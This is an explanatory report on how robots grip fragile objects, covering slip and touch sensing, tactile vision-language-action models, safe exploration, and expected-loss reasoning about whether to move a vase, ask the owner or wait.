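Slip sensing made little difference with the fragile objects, because nearly all of them weigh less than 30 g and a grip of 0.25 N was usually enough. The gripper lifted the heaviest, a raw egg of about 63 g, in four out of ten attempts without slip sensing and in eight with it. The everyday objects, such as full cans and jars, mostly weigh more than 150 g and almost always needed a tighter grip. The test included nothing quite like a porcelain vase, which is as heavy as the everyday objects and as brittle as the egg.

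According to the counts in the research paper, objects slipped in 145 of the 310 lifts, and the fingers detected 122 of those slips, or 84 percent. *Robot Hands So Sensitive They Can Grab a Potato Chip*, from UT Austin, reports that the system recognized 93 percent of slips, but that figure is the share of all lifts that the software correctly classified as slipping or not slipping. The software never reported a slip that hadn't happened, which is important because every false alarm would needlessly tighten the grip on a fragile object.

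Twenty of the 23 missed slips involved a hard-boiled egg and a box of Pocky biscuits. Both were so slippery that they slid smoothly, without the catching and releasing that the detector relies on. A glazed vase might do the same. In the other three, raw eggs and an apple rolled out sideways. The sensors also respond to temperature, because heating the air in a sealed channel raises its pressure, so a cup of hot tea could distort their readings.

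In *Gentle Grasping*, Liu, Proesmans and colleagues (2025) use cheaper hardware. Their fingertip has four small magnets under a layer of silicone. When something presses or drags on the silicone, the magnets move, and sensors beneath them convert the movement into measurements of the squeezing force and the force along the surface. Both forces become steady while the grip holds. When the object slides, the force along the surface changes much faster than the squeezing force, and the robot tightens its grip.

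They tested 20 everyday items, some of them in several states such as whole and cut, with 15 attempts each. A fixed grip of 1 N broke potato chips and damaged cake and fish. Tightening from a very light start avoided most of this, and it worked faster and more often when the size of the steps varied. A potato chip needed a reading of only 0.15 N, while an orange needed 0.6 N. (The readings are averages over four sensing points on one finger, so they aren't comparable with the total forces given elsewhere.)

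The rule for varying the steps has a drawback for brittle objects. It calls for larger steps when the fingers have barely sunk into the object, on the assumption that stiff things tolerate more force. Larger steps suit an orange better than a cake, but eggshell and porcelain are also stiff, and they crack with the least warning. Liu and colleagues do cap each step at half the starting force and plan to add a limit on the total force.

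### How people grip

People use much the same procedure, with better sensors. FORTE monitors roughly the same frequencies as a type of nerve ending in human fingertips that responds to slip. People also set their grip before contact, based on experience and what they see, as Lee and Lim (2026) note in *VisForce*.

People rarely hold an object with only the minimum force needed to keep it from slipping. *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces* describes the extra force as a safety margin. How large it should be depends on what else could go wrong. In experiments reported in *Improving Fine Control of Grasping Force during Hand–Object Interactions*, people moving objects over an obstacle gripped heavier ones harder and fragile ones more lightly. Shang and colleagues report that people use about 0 to 5 N of force with delicate objects, citing among others Gorniak,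 Zatsiorsky and Latash's 2010 study, *Manipulation of a fragile object*.

The safety margin in grip force grows for very light objects. In *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* (Hiramatsu, Kimura and colleagues, 2015), 17 adults held a device whose mass ranged from 6 to 200 g. Above 30 g, grip force rose and fell in step with the weight. Below 30 g, it fell more slowly than the weight did, so people squeezed the lightest objects harder than they needed to. A robot with a minimum grip force of 0.25 N similarly squeezes very light objects too hard. For both people and the robot, this is a problem mainly when the object is also very weak, such as a raspberry.

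### Combining a prior with touch

A robot seldom touches an object without some idea of what it is. Suppose a vision-language model gives a 30 percent chance that an object is brittle. The robot squeezes it lightly and measures a high stiffness, and such a reading is four times as likely for a brittle object as for one that isn't. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds:

odds after touching = odds before touching × 4 = (0.3/0.7) × 4 = 1.71

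Odds of 1.71 correspond to a probability of 1.71/2.71, or about 63 percent.

A soft reading would lower the probability that the object is brittle. If 80 percent of brittle objects and 20 percent of others give a stiff reading, a soft one is four times as likely from an object that isn't brittle, so the probability falls from 30 to about 10 percent. Squeezing the same spot again adds little after either reading, for the same reason that fifty photographs of one glaze are hardly better than ten.

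How far a reading should shift the probability depends on the fingers as well as on the object. A soft fingertip and the object behave like two springs in a row, and the combined stiffness is

k = k₁k₂/(k₁ + k₂)

A fingertip that gives 1 mm per newton would measure a stiffness of 0.95 N/mm when pressed against a hard plastic vase of 20 N/mm, and 0.998 N/mm against a porcelain vase of 500 N/mm. At a squeeze of about 1 N, the force readings for the two vases would differ by roughly 0.05 N, a quarter of FORTE's typical error. Such fingers can easily distinguish foam from porcelain, but the factor of four would be closer to one for porcelain and hard plastic. Lifting the vase slightly to weigh it would help more, if a camera has measured its size. Sound may also help, since researchers have built soft fingers with microphones that can identify materials.

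### Robot policies with a sense of touch

Researchers have begun to add touch sensors to vision-language-action models, which usually control only the gripper's position. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile-VLA*, trained one that also outputs a target force. When the measured force is too far from the target, the controller corrects the position:

commanded position = target position + K × (target force − measured force)

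K sets how strongly the fingers react. The model learned from 50 demonstrations for each of six objects. The researchers then tested it on those six and on six new ones, with ten attempts per object. An attempt counted as a success if the robot lifted the object the first time without visibly deforming it.

| Fragile object | In training | π0 | π0-fast | Tactile-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitaya | yes | 50% | 40% | 90% |
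| Melon | yes | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| Blueberry | no | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Paper box | no | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The two models in the middle columns have no sense of touch and can't set a force, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of touch from the benefit of force control. Tactile-VLA chose a suitable force for the blueberry based largely on what kind of object it was, then used touch to keep to that force. The test is also small. A robot that succeeds 75 percent of the time would still get ten out of ten in about one in 18 such tests. Both of the new fragile objects are soft enough to deform visibly, so the results are weak evidence about porcelain.

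One version of the model reasons in words about its failures. After wiping a blackboard at 3.5 N without removing the chalk, it increased the force to 6.7 N. It succeeded in 80 percent of attempts, compared with 15 percent for the version without this reasoning. Pushing harder after a failure is sensible with chalk, but it could damage a vase that keeps slipping.

Many touch sensors are small cameras behind a soft pad, and earlier models treated their pictures as extra images of the scene. *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead relates these pictures to force. The team built a machine that presses identical shapes into a touch sensor and into force sensors at the same time, and collected over 10 million matched readings. They used these to train a network whose internal representation of a touch picture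 corresponds to the force behind it. The resulting model, TaF-VLA, uses several recent touch pictures together, because a firm grip and one that is starting to slip can look identical in a single picture.

Over seven tasks, TaF-VLA, which uses touch as well as vision, succeeded in 64.8 percent of attempts, compared with 37.1 percent for the same kind of model using vision alone. With brittle chocolate, TaF-VLA succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts (93.3 percent) and the vision-only model in 11 of 15 (73.3 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers describe vision alone as comparable for light objects that need only a gentle grip. When they switched to touch sensors that the network hadn't trained on, TaF-VLA's success rate with chocolate fell to 73.3 percent, the same as the vision-only model's.

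Touch helped more in a task where the robot sliced jelly lying on a balloon. The robot had to detect the change in resistance when the blade reached the rubber and stop at once. TaF-VLA succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and the vision-only model in 2. TaF-VLA's failures were partly due to planning a series of movements at a time, since the force can spike before it plans again.

### Why survival is weak evidence

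If a vase survives a grip of 5 N, its damage threshold in that grasp is above 5 N, but it could be 5.1 N or 500 N. Liu and colleagues had this problem when they tried to compare the limits of their test objects. They could work out a breaking point for the potato chip because it broke, but not for the orange, which survived every grip.

Surviving one force also says little about the next. Suppose a robot starts with a 10 percent chance that the vase cracks below 5 N and a 13 percent chance that it cracks below 6 N. Before it touches the vase, the chance that the threshold lies between the two is 3 percent. Once the vase has survived 5 N, that chance becomes

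(0.13 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 3.3 percent

The danger below 5 N has gone, but the extra newton is, if anything, slightly riskier than it seemed before.

Even the lower bound applies only where the fingers touched, and an object that looks intact may already be damaged, like an egg cracked on the inside of its shell. Moisture also slowly lengthens flaws in stressed glass, so a glass that withstands a load for a second can break under the same load an hour later. Still, if the vase survived a brief 5 N grip yesterday, the same grip in the same place is probably a good choice today.

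A robot can still lift most objects safely, because if it stops tightening when the slipping stops, it never gets near the damage threshold. Objects that are heavy for their strength are the exception. If the container from the grip-force example weighed half a kilogram, a robot that tightened at every slip would crush it. Slip-seeking therefore needs a maximum force at which the robot gives up, and that maximum has to be based on something other than slip.

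### Estimating the upper limit

Stiffness alone is a poor guide to the damage threshold, as the egg and the strawberry showed, but it helps in choosing whether to limit force or movement. *Modeling of a Soft-Rigid Gripper Actuated by a Linear-Extension Soft Pneumatic Actuator* limited force to 2 N for a light bulb and a raw egg, which excessive force breaks, and limited fingertip movement to 3 mm for bread and cake, which are ruined by being squashed too far. It set both limits by first measuring what it took to lift the objects, so the limits prevent needless squeezing but don't show how much more the objects could bear.

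Some materials yield gradually before they are seriously damaged. As a robot squeezes a plum, the force rises steadily with the distance the fingers move. When the flesh begins to yield, each further millimeter adds less force than the one before, and a robot that detects this change can let go after causing only a small bruise. The method requires a period of gradual failure between the first permanent change and serious damage, and porcelain has practically none. The force on it rises at a steady rate until it cracks. A crack in glass can travel at about 1,500 m/s, so it crosses a 10 cm vase in less than a tenth of a millisecond. FORTE's sensors take a reading every half a millisecond, so a crack could cross the whole vase between two readings.

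When there are plenty of copies of an object, the robot's owner can break some to learn how much force it withstands. Lee and Lim trained a robot hand on grips at three force levels, the highest chosen to break an egg or make a toothpaste tube leak. The robot then lifted eggs in 70 percent of attempts and the tube in 80 percent. Liu and colleagues compare their own gripper with an earlier one whose makers had squeezed tofu, potato chips and bananas until the food broke. The earlier gripper succeeded 86 to 88 percent of the time, about as often as slip-seeking did on the same foods, so knowing the breaking point brought no obvious benefit for simple lifting.

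Testing the strength of a brittle design takes many copies, because hidden flaws make some copies weaker than others. If ten glasses of one design all survive 10 N, up to 26 percent of glasses of that design could still break at that force, at 95 percent confidence. Getting that upper limit below 1 percent takes about 300 glasses, all surviving. A glassware factory can test that many, but this method can't be used on the family's vase because there is only one.

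Given an object's shape and material, a solver like the one Park and colleagues used can find the force at which the object would break in any grasp, without breaking real copies. Probing can improve those inputs. For instance, the weight of a vase helps narrow down the thickness of its walls. But the model would still lack any hidden scratch, so the simulated vase would be stronger than the real one.

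Simulation is also where a robot can practice being gentle. In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and the designer can subtract a penalty for hard contact:

reward = task reward − c × max(F − F₀, 0)

F₀ is the maximum force the designer tolerates, and c is the penalty for each newton above it. If c is too high early in training, the robot learns to avoid touching anything. Suppose a successful lift earns 1 point, F₀ is 3 N and c is 0.2. A beginner that succeeds once in 20 attempts and usually squeezes with 6 N averages 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.55 points per attempt, while standing still earns zero. Designers can avoid this by raising c gradually as the robot becomes more skilled.

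This penalty is the same for 6 N on a dumbbell as for 6 N on an egg. In a simulator that tracks damage to each object, such as the one Balaji and colleagues built, the designer can penalize that damage instead. The robot may then learn to handle egg-like things more gently than dumbbell-like things. It won't learn how much force a particular vase can withstand, because that vase wasn't in the simulator.

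### Safe exploration

Mathematicians and engineers have studied a more general form of the problem: how to find a good setting by trial when some settings are unacceptable and nobody knows in advance which. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, proposed an influential method called SafeOpt. Every setting x has an unknown result f(x), and every trial must keep the result above a safety limit h. The method starts from a few settings known to be safe and extends that set by assuming that neighboring settings have similar results. More exactly, it assumes that

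|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

for some known number L. If a safe setting x has a result of at least ℓ, then any setting y for which ℓ − L × |x − y| is still above h must be safe as well. Among the safe settings that might be the best, or that might enlarge the safe set, the robot tries the one it is least sure about.

A robot could use the same method to choose its grip force on a cardboard box. Suppose a dent deeper than 3 mm is unacceptable, and each extra newton deepens the dent by at most 0.5 mm. Lower results are better here, so the inequalities are reversed. The robot squeezes with 4 N and measures a dent of 1 mm, accurate to 0.2 mm. The dent at a force F is then at most 1.2 + 0.5 × (F − 4) mm, so any force up to 7.6 N is safe. The robot can try 6 N, measure again, and extend the safe range if the dent is shallower than the worst case.

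The method has worked in practice. Sui and colleagues applied it to movie recommendations and to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted it to tuning the controller of a small flying robot. People seem to reason in a similar way. Participants in the experiments in *Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016) first considered which options were safe and then chose the best of those.

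The assumption that neighboring forces have similar results fails for a brittle object. Let the result be 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a cracked one. It stays at 1 up to the damage threshold and then drops to 0, so two forces a hundredth of a newton apart can have opposite results, and no finite L is large enough. A very large L makes the robot take steps too small to be useful, while a value borrowed from cardboard gives a mathematical guarantee that doesn't apply to the vase. L is awkward to choose even for smoother problems, and the quadrotor researchers count it as one more number to tune by hand. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants leave out L. They rely instead on a statistical model of f, which usually makes its own smoothness assumption.

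The stress at the vase's worst flaw, relative to the stress that would make the flaw grow, changes smoothly as the fingers tighten. SafeOpt would work well on porcelain if the robot could measure this ratio, but it depends on the depth of a flaw that the robot can't see or feel.

Squeezing less hard in the same grasp is almost never more damaging, so an object that survives 5 N should survive any lower force too, without any assumption about L. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) studies problems of this sort, such as finding the best dose of a drug. A doctor who wants the strongest effect has a reason to approach the limit, but a gripper can usually use any force that holds the object, so lifting a vase is an easier problem than the one SafeOpt was designed for.

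SafeOpt also requires at least one setting known to be safe. For a robot in front of an unfamiliar vase, the only such setting is not touching it. A first grip of 0.25 N is a guess, though a good one for nearly everything in a kitchen.

### When touching is the harm

A force of 0.25 N is the weight of 25 g. That is negligible for a vase, but it would flatten a dandelion clock, a moth's wing or the ash of a burnt letter that somebody hopes to read. FORTE can't grip these objects more lightly, because its force estimates are off by almost 0.25 N. No grip force is safe for them, however slippery or sticky their surfaces are.

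With other objects, even the lightest touch does harm. A fingertip leaves a mark in wet paint, smudges a pastel drawing and contaminates a sterile instrument. It can also remove something important, such as the dust on a shelf that shows where a missing object stood. Museum pieces can have several of these problems at once. An old gilded frame may have flaking gold that comes off on soft rubber, and silicone fingers can leave a residue that a conservator has to clean away. The slip test makes this worse because it lets the object slide against the fingers.

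Arrangements are at risk too. Pressing on one card in a house of cards reveals that it was holding up the rest.

A robot has to recognize such cases before it reaches out, so it must rely entirely on its prior. Some of the evidence is visible, such as a wet sheen, a "do not touch" sign or loose flakes under a picture. When the robot sees any of this, it can move a camera closer or look from another side. It can also lift the tray or board that the object stands on, if nothing on it will slide or fall over.

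## Deciding whether to act, test, ask or leave the object alone

A robot may still not know what the vase is after looking at it and perhaps touching it. It has a few guesses, each with its own chance of damage and its own value, and must decide whether to move the vase, test it further, ask somebody or leave it alone. The robot can reasonably choose by comparing the expected losses of these options, as long as it doesn't average fragility and value separately across its guesses.

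### The vase in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The vase stands in front of the box the robot has to fetch, and the robot thinks the vase is one of two things.

| | Acrylic | Heirloom ceramic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% |
| Value | €10 | €2,000 |
| Chance of breaking if moved | 0.1% | 5% |

The expected loss from moving the vase is

0.9 × 0.001 × €10 + 0.1 × 0.05 × €2,000 = €0.009 + €10 = €10.01

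Nearly all of this comes from the unlikely heirloom.

The robot can also take a detour that doesn't disturb the vase but costs €6 in extra time. Or it can ask the owner, which costs €3 for the interruption. If the owner says that the vase is acrylic, the robot moves it, at an expected loss of one cent. If it is the heirloom, the robot takes the detour. The expected cost of asking is then

€3 + 0.9 × €0.01 + 0.1 × €6 = €3.61

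Asking is therefore better than always taking the detour (€6) or moving the vase without asking (€10.01).

Multiplying the average chance of breaking by the average value understates the expected loss here, because the vase that breaks more easily is also the more valuable one. The averages are 0.59 percent and €209, and their product is only €1.23. A robot that used this figure would wrongly move the vase, because €1.23 is less than the price of a question.

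When the more fragile possibility is the less valuable one, multiplying the averages overestimates the expected loss instead. Suppose the cheap vase has the 5 percent chance of breaking and the heirloom has the 0.1 percent chance, as if it were bronze. The true expected loss is €0.65, but multiplying the averages gives €9.43, and the robot would ask the owner unnecessarily. Any program that stores one fragility score and one value score for each object can make this mistake. It needs to store a chance of damage and a value for each possibility.

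### When the choice changes

The next table varies one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Number varied (original) | Move the vase | Ask first | Always detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of heirloom (10%) | below 3.2% | 3.2% to 50% | above 50% |
| Heirloom's value (€2,000) | below €720 | above €720 | never |
| Heirloom's chance of breaking (5%) | below 1.8% | above 1.8% | never |
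| Price of a question (€3) | never | below €5.39 | above €5.39 |
| Price of the detour (€6) | above €70 | €3.34 to €70 | below €3.34 |

A rough estimate of value is often good enough. The robot should ask before handling the heirloom at either €1,000 or €10,000, so it doesn't need an appraiser. It doesn't need a precise estimate of the acrylic vase's fragility either, because the vase's chance of breaking would have to rise from 0.1 percent to about 27 percent before the robot should choose differently.

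The probability that the vase is an heirloom matters more. If a vision-language model estimates it at 2 percent when the correct figure is 10 percent, the robot calculates an expected loss of €2.01 and moves the vase, although the real expected loss is five times as high. The chance of breaking the vase is also uncertain, because it depends on how reliably the robot moves things. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that the confidence of such models often doesn't match their success rate, and proposes two simple corrections. One averages the confidence over several wordings of the instruction, and the other rescales it for each part of the movement.

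### What information is worth

The value of information is how much it lowers the expected cost of the best choice. Without an answer, the robot's best choice is the €6 detour. With a free and reliable answer, its expected cost would be €0.61. The answer is worth the difference, €5.39, so the robot should not ask a question that costs more than that. Learning the vase's exact age would be worth nothing if the robot would do the same thing whatever the age.

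A test can be worth more than a question even if it is less reliable. Suppose the robot can judge the vase's weight by lifting one edge, which costs €0.50 in time and has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the heirloom. That risk adds €0.20 to the expected cost. Suppose the test identifies 90 percent of heirlooms correctly and mistakes 5 percent of acrylic vases for heirlooms. If the robot moves the vase after an "acrylic" result and takes the detour after a "ceramic" one, the total expected cost is about €2.52, compared with €3.61 for asking. Asking would be better if the test missed more than about 22 percent of heirlooms.

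After a "ceramic" result, the probability of an heirloom is 67 percent. That is above the 50 percent limit in the table, so the robot should take the detour without asking.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply the same reasoning to a simulated robot that has just failed at a task. It can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. They measure costs in units of one retry: the right repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated person gives a correct answer 80 percent of the time, an unhelpful one 15 percent and a wrong one 5 percent. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is correct, the expected costs are

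acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same expected loss at p = 0.59, so a robot that is right 40 percent of the time should ask (5.4 against 7.0 for acting) and one that is right 80 percent of the time should act (3.0 against 4.8 for asking). If a question adds a loss of only 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82. If it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

The six open vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested didn't behave this way. The models didn't adjust how often they asked when the price of a question changed fourfold, and their stated confidence didn't predict whether a diagnosis was right. Whether they declined to give a diagnosis often depended on the layout of the prompt. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list of answers to the beginning cut refusals from 78–100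 percent to 0–6 percent. These models are fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's confidence.

They also found that the robot could sometimes use its own sensors instead of asking a person. When an object slipped during a lift, a simple classifier using force measurements identified the cause 99 percent of the time, while no camera-based method exceeded 55 percent. Once they received the force data as a few lines of text, four of the six models diagnosed failures better than guessing the same cause every time. A robot should check such data before asking someone.

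### Losses that can't be undone

If the owner is out, the robot can wait. Suppose there is no detour this time and having the box now is worth €12 to the owner. Moving the vase now gains €12 − €10.01 = €1.99 on average, so a robot that considers only what it can do now will move it.

But the owner will be home this evening, when having the box will still be worth €9. If the robot waits and asks, it can fetch the box if the vase is acrylic and leave everything alone if it is the heirloom. The expected gain is

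0.9 × (€9 − €0.01) − €3 = €5.09

Waiting is the better choice because the damage would be permanent and the robot will learn something by evening. If a restorer could make a broken heirloom as good as new for €20, moving the vase immediately would gain €11.89. If nobody could ever tell the robot what the vase was, waiting would only reduce the value of the box, and moving the vase in the evening would lose €1.01 on average.

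Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that irreversible development of wild land should go more slowly when the land's future value is uncertain. A wild valley can still be flooded for a reservoir next year, but nobody can restore the original once it has been flooded. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the benefit of keeping the choice open until more is known.

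Waiting can cause permanent losses too, so leaving an object alone isn't always the better choice. If water is dripping toward a box of photographs behind a vase, a robot that leaves the vase alone might save it but lose the photographs. The robot also needs to know which kinds of damage are permanent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of research on side effects, gives a broken vase as an example of irreversible damage and marks on a wall, which somebody can paint over, as an example of reversible damage.

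### Worst-case rules and caps on risk

Expected loss depends on probabilities that may be wrong, so some designers prefer rules that don't use them. The next table gives the expected cost of each option for each kind of vase. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option for that kind of vase.

| Option | If acrylic | If heirloom | Higher cost | Higher regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
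| Move the vase | €0.01 | €100 | €100 | €94 |
| Always detour | €6 | €6 | €6 | €5.99 |
| Ask first | €3.01 | €9 | €9 | €3 |

A robot that minimizes the worst-case cost always takes the detour, even if the chance of an heirloom is one in a million, because the rule doesn't depend on how likely each case is. The rule becomes more extreme if the robot uses the cost of the worst possible accident instead of the average cost. The arm might conceivably knock the vase over during the detour, so the detour could also cost €2,000, and standing still then looks like the only acceptable option.

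A robot that never moves anything won't break a vase. But if someone needs a box that is near the vase, a person has to fetch it, and that person might break the vase.

Minimizing the largest regret avoids some of this, because it counts losses from unnecessary caution. In the vase example, it leads the robot to ask, as minimizing expected cost does. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports experiments in which a program had only partial information about what its user wanted. Plans chosen by minimizing the largest regret had much lower actual regret than plans chosen by the worst-case rule. But this method still doesn't take probabilities into account. If the chance of an heirloom were 1 percent, moving the vase would cost €1.01 on average, and the robot would still pay €3 to ask.

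Another approach is to cap the chance of damage. With a cap of 1 percent, the robot may move the vase, which has an average chance of breaking of 0.59 percent, even though the expected loss is €10.01. The same cap would stop it from moving a €10 vase with a 2 percent chance of breaking, even though the expected loss is only 20 cents. A cap on each action also allows risk to build up. A robot that accepts a 0.5 percent chance of damage 200 times has a 63 percent chance of damaging something.

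*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a more targeted cap on errors for a robot that can receive extra verbal instructions while it works. Because these instructions sometimes make the robot perform worse, the software scores how much they should help in each situation and permits them only above a threshold. It sets the threshold by applying conformal prediction, which Hashimoto and colleagues used to find an object's plausible owners, to the scores of past cases where instructions did harm. If new cases resemble the old ones, the software will permit instructions in at most a fraction α of the cases where they would do harm.

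A robot could use the same procedure, with α set to 5 percent, to limit how often it moves heirlooms. It would need scores from at least 19 heirlooms that it should have left alone, because with fewer scores, the cutoff would fall past the end of the sorted list. Moving a €200 heirloom would also count the same toward the limit as moving a €20,000 one.

Expected loss also has weaknesses. Guessing that the vase has a 0.01 percent chance of being a €10 million museum piece would add €50 to the expected loss at the same 5 percent chance of breaking, more than everything else in the calculation. Expected loss is also the same for a certain loss of €10 and a one-in-200 chance of losing €2,000, although many owners would rather pay the €10. And someone has to express a family's distress and the robot's lost time in the same unit. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that it is hard to trade off a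 task against its side effects when the two have different units, and that the trade-off depends on how much harm the user will tolerate.

For most household objects, these weaknesses matter less than the weaknesses of a rule that ignores value or probability. A reasonable compromise is to minimize expected loss for ordinary things and, for anything the owner calls irreplaceable, add a strict cap on the total risk of damage over the whole year.

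### Choosing which questions to ask

A shelf may hold dozens of objects, and most don't affect the route to the box. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a method for a robot to choose the few questions that matter. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission. An impact penalty would discourage changes without finding out whether the user minds them.

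In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room that contains a carpet, several doors, and boxes that may hold fragile objects. The robot works out the best plan for each combination of features it might be allowed to change. If none of those plans would move a certain box, it has no reason to ask about that box. From the features that at least one plan would change, it chooses up to k to ask about in a single interruption, to minimize its largest possible regret at not having asked about others.

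The researchers tested this in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets that the user might not want dirtied. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and used less computation. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when there were ten relevant carpets and it could ask about four.

That robot already knew one safe route and was looking for a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot may start without knowing a safe route. It tries to find one, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible. The researchers call standing still "trivially safe" and rule it out by requiring the robot to reach its goal.

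The order of the questions can change how many the robot needs to ask. Suppose there are two routes to the box, and both require moving the vase. One also requires moving a lamp, and the other a stack of plates. The robot estimates a 50 percent chance that the owner will let it move the vase and 60 percent for each of the others. If it asks about the vase first, a "no" rules out both routes, and it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it starts with the lamp because a "yes" is more likely, it needs 2.24. Zhang and colleagues work through the same case with abstract features. In their simulations, two quick methods for choosing the next question needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, that strategy took about 41 seconds to calculate each question.

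Both methods assume that the robot knows exactly what its actions will do, that the user understands its questions and answers them correctly, and that permission for one object is no evidence about permission for another. They also allow no degrees of permission. A robot that followed them strictly would leave a used paper cup alone until somebody gave permission to move it, just as it would the heirloom.

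When the 2020 method proves that no safe route exists, the robot stops and tells the user. As Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, this doesn't suit situations where the robot should finish the job and do as little harm as possible. For example, a robot clearing a path for an ambulance crew should move the vase.

### Calibrated requests for help

A robot can also ask when it isn't sure what an instruction means. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one.

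In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. KnowNo also uses conformal prediction, here to decide which options are plausible enough to keep. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if there are more, it asks the user to choose. The designer sets a target, such as 85 percent of tasks completed correctly, and the software calibrates the cutoff on about 400 example scenes with known answers.

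| Test on a real robot | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Scenes or trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler cutoff | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting toy food, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler cutoff | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans with fewer questions than the simpler cutoff, but it still asked for help in two-thirds of the kitchen scenes. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot would probably ask less often in an ordinary kitchen. With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, KnowNo still met the kitchen target but asked for help in 86 percent of scenes.

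The guarantee assumes that new scenes resemble the calibration scenes, that the user answers correctly, that the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out the plan. The last assumption failed fairly often in the kitchen, where 87 percent of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76 percent of tasks.

For fragile objects, a bigger problem is that the guarantee limits how often mistakes happen, regardless of how much damage they do. Suppose every calibration scene contains a vase like the invented one, and the language model always gives "move it" a probability of 0.9 and "go around it" 0.1. Moving the vase is the right plan in 90 percent of scenes, above the 85 percent target. With enough calibration scenes, KnowNo will keep only "move it" and never ask. It will meet its target but move every heirloom, at an expected loss of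 €10.01 per vase.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, account for cases where a robot can't carry out the plan it chooses. Their system generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and describes it in words. A vision-language model then selects the outcomes that fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. If several outcomes remain plausible, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct the movement, then learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, this improved results by 30 percent over methods that didn't calibrate the model's judgments. A robot fetching a vase needs to distinguish these cases, because the owner's answer about which vase to bring won't fix a grip that is too tight.

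### Asking before a catastrophe

KnowNo needs calibration data, and a robot can't safely collect it by breaking vases. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a program that starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. A catastrophe is any harm that can't be repaired. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the program tries to keep the product of these probabilities high. Even if each decision is 99.9 percent safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe across a thousand of them is only 37 percent.

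They first prove that, in the worst case, a program that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor could have avoided it. A program can do better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm mostly follows whichever policy has best matched the mentor's past answers, and occasionally asks a question to check. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. As the number of decisions grows, its extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of decisions on which it asks both shrink toward zero.

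That share can shrink very slowly. For T decisions in situations described by n numbers, the upper limit falls roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

After a million decisions, this factor is 0.1 if one number describes each situation, but 0.72 if ten numbers do. These are worst-case limits and leave out other factors, so a real program might ask far less. But a household robot needs far more than ten numbers to describe a shelf, so these limits don't guarantee its owner much relief from questions.

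The proof also assumes that an action that was safe in one situation will be nearly as safe in a similar one. SafeOpt relies on much the same assumption, and it can fail for the vase too. If the robot's sensors can't tell the acrylic vase from the heirloom, the robot will treat them as the same situation. After the mentor has told it to move the acrylic one, it will move the heirloom without asking.

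*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to programs that also have to do something useful. It gives the example of a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A program without prior knowledge can't work out which is which, but a mentor can tell it. Under similar assumptions, the paper's algorithm gets an average reward that approaches the mentor's, while asking for help less and less often. Standing still wouldn't achieve this, because a mentor who fetches boxes would get more reward.

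### The burden of questions

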